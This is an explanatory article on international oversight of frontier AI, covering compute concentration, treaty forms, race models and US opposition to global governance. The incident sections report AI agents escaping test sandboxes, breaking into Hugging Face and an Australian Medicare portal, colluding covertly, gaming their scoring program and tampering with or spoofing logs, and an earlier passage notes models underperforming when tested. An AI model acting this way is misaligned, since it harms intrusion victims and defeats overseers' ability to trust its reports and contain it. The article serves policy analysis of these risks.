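# Shared international oversight of frontier AI models

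## What there is to oversee, and who builds it

Shared international oversight of frontier AI models is an arrangement in which several states apply common rules, tests or reporting duties to the most capable AI systems, whether or not international law requires them to. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. The same model can write software, answer scientific questions and draft a contract, whereas a task-specific system might only read X-rays. A model that led the field two years ago may be ordinary now, so any rule for frontier models needs a way to decide which models count. The United States decides this through a classified process that President Trump set up by executive order in June 2026 (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

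### The life of a model

Developers train a frontier model by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust billions of internal numbers (the model's parameters, or weights) until the model predicts its training data well. They then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Analysts measure the processing power this takes, called compute, in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP).

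Training on this scale is hard to hide completely. The largest AI supercomputer identified in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion in hardware and drew as much power as 250,000 households. An overseer can look for the building, the chip orders and the power line. Pilz and colleagues expect power shortages to push companies towards spreading single training runs over several sites, though, which would make the runs harder to spot. The model itself is much harder to inspect. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, dataset size or training time of several of their largest models, although outsiders can still estimate the compute.

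A government can stop a training run by refusing a permit or electricity, if its law allows that, or by cutting off the supply of chips. That supply is concentrated at several steps. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists ASML in lithography machines, TSMC in making the most advanced chips and Nvidia in designing AI chips among the companies that hold at least 80% of the world market at their step.

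Developers then test whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability (help with a cyberattack, say) at which extra safeguards apply. They set these thresholds themselves, and according to the United Nations panel no outside body verifies them. Many countries now have an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Under the June executive order, a developer may also give the federal government up to 30 days with a model before release, but Tanner and colleagues point out that the order disclaims any mandatory licence. An overseer with the legal power to delay a release could use it at this stage. Without that power, governments mostly see the results that developers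 choose to share.

The tests have weaknesses. A model may have memorised the answers during training, and some models can recognise that they are being tested and perform worse than they could. A bad result is therefore stronger evidence of danger than a good result is of safety. Testing can also cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation escaped their containment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* recounts.

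Before release, and sometimes long before it, a company may use the model on its own projects, and this is the stage outsiders see least. The United Nations panel writes that AI developers reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code, and some forecasters expect the practice to speed up the development of the next generation of models. An oversight rule that takes effect only on release would not cover this earlier use. To monitor it, an overseer would need an auditor inside the company with access to its records. To stop it, the overseer would also need the authority to restrict what the company's staff may do with their own model. Few governments would be comfortable asking for these powers, and fewer would grant them to foreigners.

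Release takes two main forms. In one, the developer offers the model as an online service. Users send requests while the weights stay on machines the developer controls, so the developer can watch for misuse, suspend a customer or withdraw the model. A government can also make it do so. In June 2026 a US directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days.

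The other form is the open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone can run or modify it. Nobody can recall the model after that, and users can remove its safeguards. The United Nations panel rates the developer's ability to limit misuse as "almost none". For closed models, it rates that ability as the maximum available but still insufficient. An overseer's last useful chance to act on an open-weight model is therefore before publication. Open weights still appeal to other countries because sensitive data can stay in the country and no foreign company or government can revoke access. The June shutdown probably made that argument more persuasive.

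Finally, a model may operate as an agent, a system that plans and acts towards a goal with tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a company's accounts. The damage an agent can do depends on its credentials, tools and network access as well as on the model, so an overseer would inspect these and, if necessary, cut them off. The evidence comes largely from logs and incident reports, and some of it crosses borders. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had got into non-public files on the country's Medicare statistics portal, though a government review found that it had reached no sensitive personal data. That agent, too, was still in testing, so the stages overlap. Cases like this are the reason for an incident channel, a direct line for governments to warn each other of serious AI incidents.

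Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that states can constrain the development and deployment of frontier models in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. This seems right for a large data centre or an online service. It seems less plausible for internal use, and constraints come too late for weights that have already been published.

### Who builds them

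According to the United Nations panel, the United States held about 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers in 2025, China 15% and the rest of the world 10%. UN News (2026) reports that companies from the same two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models.

The shares come from the dataset of Pilz and colleagues, which runs to March 2025 and covers an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. They still believe the overall distribution is broadly representative. They also warn that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, since customers elsewhere can rent it through the cloud.

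Ownership of AI compute is also concentrated. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models and hardware, found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI also estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier developers, so these shares are a better guide to who could train a frontier model than to who is training one. China's position is weaker still in chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's, measured in compute.

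A count of models gives China a larger part. Stanford HAI lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea, with no other country above one. (The UN panel cites the same index for 59 and 35. The underlying database grows as Epoch AI adds models, which may explain the gap.) Companies alone produced 87 of the year's 95. The main corporate developers were these:

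| Country | Developers, with notable models released in 2025 |
|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI (19), Google (12), Anthropic (7), xAI (5), Meta (3), Nvidia (2) |
| China | Alibaba (11), DeepSeek (4), ByteDance (3), Moonshot (3), Z.ai (3), MiniMax (2) |
| South Korea | LG AI Research (4) |

Epoch AI calls a model "notable" if it advanced the state of the art, had historical significance or drew many citations. The table therefore shows activity rather than how powerful the models were, and it includes some models that were not at the frontier.

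Two governments and about a dozen companies could thus bring most frontier development under common rules. If either government stayed out, a large part of that development would not be covered. Middle powers, states with economic or diplomatic weight that do not host the leading frontier developers, have to bargain for influence over models built elsewhere. A few have leverage, such as the Netherlands, where ASML is based. The United Nations panel cites a count of 118 countries, most of them in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions of AI governance.

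### What kind of agreement

The lightest form of coordination is a political declaration, in which leaders state a common position. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Their statement does not oblige anyone to carry out the tests.

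A voluntary code is more detailed and sets out practices that companies or states promise to follow. A recent example is the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments on "responsible development" that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse names Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories.

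Under mutual recognition, a test or certificate accepted in one country counts in another. Aviation authorities do this with aircraft. Mutual recognition depends on tests that both countries trust, and the UN panel found no AI evaluation standards that are comparable across jurisdictions.

States can also form a club that requires members to follow agreed rules and in return gives them something outsiders do not get, perhaps chips, access to models or easier trade. Pax Silica, an American-led group of 24 signatories, has some features of a club, but it focuses on the supply of chips, AI and minerals. Its founding declaration is nonbinding.

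A treaty is a written agreement under international law, and it normally binds a state once the state has ratified it. Some treaties also create an organisation with inspectors, as the International Atomic Energy Agency has for nuclear material. Inspection is one method of verification, which is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. An international organisation does not need the power to inspect. Twenty-nine countries have signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and Chinese officials describe as a platform for cooperation on innovation.

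A treaty is "binding" in the legal sense that each state party owes a duty to the others. If a state breaks that duty, the others can demand that it stop and repair the damage, and they may take lawful countermeasures. They can go to an international court only if the state has accepted that court's jurisdiction, and no world police force will enforce the judgment. A state that abandons a voluntary commitment breaks no law, though it may lose trust or the cooperation it hoped to get in exchange. A binding treaty can therefore go unenforced, and governments and companies may keep to a voluntary standard because it suits them. The literature review *International AI Institutions* similarly notes that "soft law", meaning informal norms that are less precise and harder to enforce than treaties, still finds followers. It also notes that the US tends to prefer nonbinding agreements to treaties.

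Treaties bind states, but the developers are companies, so an agreement between the United States and China would normally bind OpenAI or Alibaba only through each country's own law. A country can also impose binding duties on its companies without an international agreement.

### Three aims under one name

People who call for international cooperation on AI may have different aims. Some want to reduce the risk of cyberattacks, of AI helping someone build a biological weapon, or of an AI system escaping human control. Others want compatible national rules, so that developers do not have to pass a different test in every market. A third aim is benefit sharing, which gives countries or groups outside the leading developers access to AI, the capacity to use it or part of the income from it. *International AI Institutions* describes separate institutional models for the corresponding tasks of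 enforcing restrictions, coordinating regulation and distributing benefits.

An agreement can serve one of these aims while doing nothing for another, or even harming it. If two countries accept each other's weak tests, their rules become compatible but no one is safer. Publishing a model's weights spreads its benefits but gives up control over its misuse, while restricting a dangerous model to a few trusted users keeps that control at the expense of wider access. But some measures serve several aims. Most countries lack the expertise to assess a frontier model, so training their regulators would help with both safety and access.

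Governments and other participants already disagree about what should come first. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Advocates of oversight who treat safety as the obvious common ground may therefore misjudge the governments that would have to sign an agreement.

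### Early December 2026

At the start of December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI but had no binding agreement on frontier models. The newest commitments were voluntary and came from companies. On 3 December the Trump administration met the six companies that had signed its AI accord: SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. They agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The UN General Assembly was due to hold an informal meeting on responsible AI on 15 December.

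## Why competing states might accept common limits

The companies' promises of December 2026 followed a summer in which AI agents broke into other people's computers, some of them in other countries. These incidents give supporters of common oversight their plainest argument, since a government that regulates only its own companies cannot protect its citizens from a foreign developer's mistakes. Their other main argument is that a company or government may want to be more careful but press on for fear that a rival will overtake it. Slowing down together would let competitors take more care without losing their place.

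### Harm that crosses borders

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. About 1,200 agents took a test called ExploitGym, each in its own sandbox, a sealed environment meant to isolate it from the other agents and the internet. The agents found unauthorised ways to communicate, exploited flaws in the infrastructure they shared, got onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems. OpenAI traced most of this activity to an internal research model comparable in scale to its GPT-5.6 Sol, running under reduced safeguards.

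Investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining an attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR counted more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and 700 agents in the attack. The agents seem to have been looking for information about how the scoring program worked. The investigators also judged 7% of the transcripts they examined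 to be spoofed, which should worry anyone who plans to oversee agents by reading their logs.

The intrusion into Hugging Face began with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the company's data-processing pipeline, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The agents then gained higher privileges and moved through internal systems. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. It could tell that an autonomous agent system was behind the attack, but not which model. The company went to law enforcement and published a disclosure on 16 July, and OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI could have known earlier, because its own technical report, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*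 (2026) summarises, lists several missed signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

Hugging Face is an American company, so American courts and regulators could deal with this breach without any international agreement. But the company could not identify its attacker for days, which is worrying for other governments because a foreign ministry in the same position might have suspected a hostile state.

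The Australian case did cross a border. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI had asked an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then got into the Medicare statistics portal.

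OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. The agency noticed the email almost 36 hours later, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September, 92 days after it happened. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI documented the breach, about 29 more passed before it wrote to Australia, and the last nine passed inside the Australian government.

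The harm was small. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI said the delay after August was because it had been validating the facts. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called both the delay and the way OpenAI gave notice unacceptable. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said it is better "to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

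According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. The company's agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents with misaligned agents, meaning agents that took actions their users did not intend. It was spending more than US$500,000 a day searching about 50 petabytes of records for other incidents. Most victims would have neither the records nor the money for such a search, so they depend on the developer to look for incidents and tell them.

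OpenAI did get faster at reporting incidents. When one of its agents broke into a New South Wales government system in the week before the hearing, the company told the state within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Kwon credited new monitoring that raises an alarm during tests. He also said that the company had been trying to devise its own standard for voluntary disclosure and would support mandatory reporting because it would set clear expectations, even though the faster response might suggest that embarrassment works without much government action. Australia is considering a reporting requirement. If dozens of countries write their own, a developer with an incident in several of them will face a different deadline and form in each. A common rule could set one deadline and name one office in each country, and a government-to-government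 incident channel would also help. However, no treaty would have shortened the nine days that passed within the Australian government.

Deliberate misuse is a separate danger. Someone in one country can use a model from a second to attack a victim in a third. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, lists cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the serious risks of AI. According to his *Policy on the AI Exponential*, models went within four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, with similar gains in biology. He argues elsewhere that a model's usefulness to an attacker depends on the safeguards its developer builds and how well the developer tests them. If so, weak safeguards on any capable model that a country's enemies can reach put that country at risk, wherever the developer is.

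Amodei sells these models, so he has inside knowledge but also an interest in how powerful they appear. The breaches of 2026 were all digital, so the case for common limits on biological help rests more on tests and expert judgement than on known incidents. That case may still be the easier one to make to a rival state, because a pathogen released in one country can spread to any other. Developers' own precautions are also uneven. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) notes that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds for extra caution but share no benchmark.

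### How a race wears down caution

Cross-border harm explains why a victim would want common rules, but not why the United States or China would accept limits on its own developers. Supporters usually explain that with the logic of races, which *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) puts into a small mathematical model.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

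The maximum *μ* sets how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If *μ* is 10, a team that drops all its precautions gains one point in a contest where skills can differ by up to ten. If *μ* is 0.5, a team with no precautions beats any completely safe team, however skilled.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Two governments could be on polite terms and still have high enmity if each believed that the other's victory would leave it helpless.

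Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. The easiest case is the one where nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then pick the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team trims its safety by a tiny amount *ε*:

- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning, as opposed to watching a rival win, is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so it gains *εse*/*μ*.
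- In the cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk *ε* of disaster. These cases have probability 1/*n*, so the cost is *ε*/*n*.

The gain and loss from being less careful are equal at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), and if *μ* is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety. More teams raise the danger under this formula because a team that wins only one time in five seldom suffers the consequences of its own carelessness, while the extra chance of winning is worth as much to it as it would be with fewer teams.

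The paper also solves the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* = 1, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

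Knowledge of the teams' capabilities raises the risk of disaster in every row of the table. A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions because it cannot win otherwise. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the strongest always wins, but it takes risks to stay ahead of a close follower. Its safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster.

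Adding teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal (a high *μ*). At *μ* = 5 and enmity 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams gamble and five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

The result on information is awkward for advocates of oversight, most of whom want developers to be more open. But the model only covers information about capability. An inspector who could confirm that a rival is taking precautions would provide information that the teams in the model never have. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy can get in the way of trust, and that coordination could let teams agree to leave the equilibrium. Governments should probably think about which facts to share. Confirming that a rival has run its safety tests seems useful, but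 publishing exactly how far behind the rival is could make the leader nervous.

None of these percentages is a forecast. The model has a single race with a single winner, and only the winner can cause a disaster. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Medicare during testing, before any team had won. The score *c* − *s* also assumes that caution always slows a team down. Amodei (2026) partly disputes this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that responsible practices help a company recruit and that rivals copy them once they lose candidates over them. He calls this a "Race to the Top", though he grants that commercial competition also discourages them. To the extent that he is right, the model exaggerates how much safety slows a team down, and therefore the danger.

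### An illustration with two states

A simpler game brings out what governments would have to believe before they agreed to hold back. The numbers below are only an illustration. Two states can each hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets 3. A state that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. If both race, each gets 1. Any racing, by one state or by both, also carries a chance *q* of a disaster that costs each state 20. The expected results for one state are:

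| Chance of disaster, *q* | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 4% | 3 | 3.2 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 3 | 2 | −2 | −1 |

At 4%, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the other holds back, racing yields 3.2 instead of 3, and if the other races, it yields 0.2 instead of −0.8. So both race and end up with 0.2 each, although they could have had 3 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Under an agreement to hold back, either state could still gain 0.2 by cheating, so the penalty for cheating would have to be greater than that.

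At 10%, a state that expects the other to hold back is no longer tempted to race, because it gets 3 by holding back too and only 2 by racing. If it expects the other to race, it should race too, because −1 is better than −2. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and the states end up in whichever one they expect. This is an assurance game, in which each side mostly needs confidence that the other will hold back.

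The change comes at *q* = 5%, where racing alone yields exactly 3. Above that point, a state should hold back if it thinks the probability that the other will too is at least 1/(20*q*), which is one half when *q* is 10% and one quarter when *q* is 20%. Fear therefore reduces the trust a state needs, but never to zero. At any *q*, a state that is certain its rival will race still does better by racing, because it faces the same risk either way and racing still earns it 1.

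That conclusion depends on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. Suppose the chance of disaster is 10% with one racer and 20% with two. If both states race, each gets −3, while a state that holds back alone gets −2, so a state should hold back even if the other does not. People who think their country should slow down alone are in effect assuming something like this. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that a slower American frontier would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models available, presumably to copy.

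The two states may also disagree about *q*. If one puts it at 10% and the other at 4%, the second will race whatever the first does, and the first will race too if it realises this. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, concludes from this that somebody must properly scare the sceptics, particularly China.

There is no agreed value for *q*. The Korea Times cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that advanced AI ends humanity within thirty years. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher whom Smith quotes, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Both figures are personal judgements. Extinction would also be a far larger loss than the 20 in the example, and the size of the loss matters as much as its probability. A 1% chance of losing 200 has the same effect on the choice as a 10% chance of losing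 20, so a government could think disaster very unlikely and still have good reason to hold back.

A state could also think disaster fairly likely and still race, if it believed the prize was large enough. If racing alone were worth 10 instead of 4, a state would be tempted to race until *q* reached 35%. President Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins" and Treasury Secretary Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter if China took the lead are both claims about the size of that prize. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* applies a newer two-player model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute to both statements, and notes that a huge advantage for the winner reduces the scope for rational agreement more than any other factor.

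The Leuven model also covers cases where one player is ahead. Its inputs are the winner's advantage, the capability gap, the cost of losing control and uncertainty about whether the prize exists at all. In some conditions both players pause or both race. In others both would like to pause but fear that the other will not, much as in the 10% case above. In the remaining case, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. According to The New Indian Express, the model's way out of this case is for the laggard to take catastrophe more seriously, which cutting its chip supply does not achieve. If this result applies to real governments, which is uncertain, evidence about risk would do more than export controls to help reach an agreement with China.

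### What the developers did, and what they asked for

Developers have behaved roughly as these models predict. In February 2026 Anthropic, which had presented itself as the cautious company, ended its unconditional pledge to pause. This is consistent with the race argument, since even a company that took the risk seriously would drop such a pledge if it expected its competitors to carry on. It doesn't prove the argument, because a company that simply wanted the revenue would do the same.

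In July 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling on the US government to support an international effort. The effort would create technical and regulatory means of controlling how fast automated AI development advances, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number of signatures later rose to 1,224. The signatories argue that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally, according to the text reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

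The signatories' request is modest, since they want governments to have a way to slow AI development later and do not ask for a slowdown now. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague. It also reported that the US government could already slow individual companies: besides the suspension of Anthropic's two models in June, US officials had made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Washington had no way to slow all frontier developers, including those in China. Altman spoke of the need to slow down that same week, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus among the people building AI that no single lab could risk slowing down alone.

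*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, is the most detailed industry proposal. Amodei gives two reasons for slowing the growth of capabilities. First, AI has begun to help build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, which he thinks could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. Second, the Hugging Face attack persuaded him that a more capable swarm with similar faults could do enormous damage. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, but he does not derive this fear from a measurement.

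Amodei's plan has three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they could check training as well as finished models. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where competition law or other laws would forbid such agreements between rivals. Finally, the United States and other democracies would seek coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately but made the other two conditional on what others do.

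That division makes sense in a race. A company that admits evaluators gives up some privacy and staff time but loses little speed, so it can act before its rivals do. If it limits its own progress, it could lose its position. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing, OpenAI promised to let evaluators in as well, and Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis expressed support. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November, which is stronger evidence than statements of support, but this is the part of the plan that requires the least sacrifice.

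A slowdown is worthwhile only if the extra time is used well. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the faults that researchers needed to study. He now believes that an extra year or two, spent on making models reliable and understanding how they work, could greatly reduce the risk. If he is wrong, a slowdown would mostly postpone the danger, and the 3 points each in the example would be too high. In his November sequel, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and instead outlines laws on risk assessment, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits.

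The person who made the proposal stood to gain from it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race when the proposal was made and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead has an interest in rules that keep everyone in their current positions, so critics can fairly ask who would write those rules.

Neither government took up the idea of a slowdown. Trump rejected it and called fear of AI a "hoax", and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's essay as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly. The two countries did agree later that month to hold a dialogue. Judging by public statements, Washington behaved like the 4% state in the example, or like one that sees an enormous prize. The obstacle for Beijing seems to have been different, in that it doubted American motives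 more than the risk.

### What each would gain

The United States has the most to lose from a careless race, because most of the leading developers test their models there and Hugging Face, the best-known victim so far, is American. It also has the most to lose from stopping alone. As Amodei presents it, an agreement that also covered China would give American companies time for safety work without giving up the lead. This is most attractive to an American president whose view falls between two extremes, because one who thinks the lead is safe anyway may see little value in an agreement, and one who thinks everything depends on the lead may not trust China to comply.

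China would gain protection from accidents in American laboratories, over which it now has no influence. It would also gain a say in the rules and, if they slowed development, some restraint on a competitor with about five times as much computing power. The value of these gains depends on what China would have to accept in return. Amodei wants to combine coordination with tight controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes his aim of keeping the democracies' lead "as large as possible", to give them breathing room.

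The race model gives the follower a reason to hold back, because a leader with a wide margin can be more careful. The follower benefits from a safer leader but must accept that it will probably never catch up. A government in that position could easily refuse, or agree and cheat. If the United States wants China to hold back voluntarily, it will probably have to offer something besides safety, or begin with limits that do not affect who is ahead. In November 2024 the two countries agreed that decisions about nuclear weapons should not be left to AI, and neither had to give up a commercial advantage to do so. A ban on AI help with biological weapons would be similar. According to The New Indian Express, such a ban is the lowest of Amodei's four levels of possible coordination with China, and a full pause is the highest.

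Middle powers face a simpler calculation about risk. In the illustration, a third state that builds no frontier models has nothing to gain from the race but still loses 20 if disaster strikes, so it wants the others to hold back at any level of risk above zero. At *q* = 4%, it expects to lose 0.8 whenever anyone races. This reasoning fits the September call for mandatory testing, most of whose signatories host no leading developer. Most of them could not realistically build rival models instead. Even the European Union has only about 5% of the world's computing power, according to The Korea Times.

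Middle powers do benefit from the AI race. Their hospitals and companies use the models, and would wait longer for better ones if frontier development slowed. Prompt notice of a breach would have helped Australia considerably without disadvantaging its AI users. These governments may therefore accept rules on testing and reporting more readily than a limit on the speed of development, particularly the many that put access to AI ahead of safety.

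## The case against common rules

A government that fears AI accidents may still refuse common rules because it expects them to burden it more than its rivals, or because it distrusts whoever would write and enforce them. The United States government gives both reasons. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, called the administration and its allies "lonely" in wanting AI to accelerate without ground rules from governments. That isolation matters less because most of the companies the rules would cover are American.

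### Innovation and the American lead

The fullest official statement comes from Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In February 2026 he told governments in New Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He argued that policy built around speculative risks holds back competition and cuts developing countries off from the AI economy. He cited nuclear power as a warning, because he thinks it could have brought abundance but the world left that potential unrealised for decades. He wants each country to regulate AI for its own people, mostly by sector and use.

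Kratsios took the same position at the UN Security Council on 23 September, saying that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) quotes President Trump at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of a technology he called "almost completely good". He referred to it as SI, for super intelligence, which has been his administration's name for AI since September and does not imply a system beyond human ability. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that Trump had told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes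 the technology "sound fake".

There are serious arguments against common rules. If a useful model arrives a year late, people lose whatever it would have done for them in that year, and nobody can identify the patients or businesses that went without. A common limit on the pace of development also hurts the leader more than the followers, who can use the time to catch up. It might even slow safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing but fairly presents the argument that safety researchers need capable models to study and may increasingly need them as assistants.

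The best reply is that many common rules would not slow anyone down much. Kratsios himself names lack of public trust and uncertainty about regulation as the two main limits on American adoption of AI, and a shared test or reporting form could help with both. His nuclear example also supports common rules, since accidents did much to turn the public against nuclear power.

The United States has also been less absolute in practice than in its speeches. In February it joined 91 countries and international organisations in signing the Delhi Declaration, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. Four days before Trump spoke in Shenzhen, it signed a declaration with nine partner countries on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. The administration seems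 willing to coordinate when it chooses its partners and nobody can compel it.

The reply works for testing and incident reports but not for a cap on the pace of development, because a cap is meant to slow companies down. Supporters of a cap have to show that the safety gained is worth the delay. The American objection to binding treaties may also outlast Trump. The Carnegie Endowment's *Retreat, Rebel, Replace, or Reform* describes high legislative hurdles to treaties in the United States and says this administration differs from its predecessors mainly in how hostile it is to multilateral bodies.

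### A rival that signs and cheats

Even if the cap would be worth the delay if everyone kept to it, a state might expect its rival to sign, keep developing AI in secret and win the race. Advocates of racing make this argument. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote several, including the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks the survival of the free world is at stake. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people in every cognitive field.

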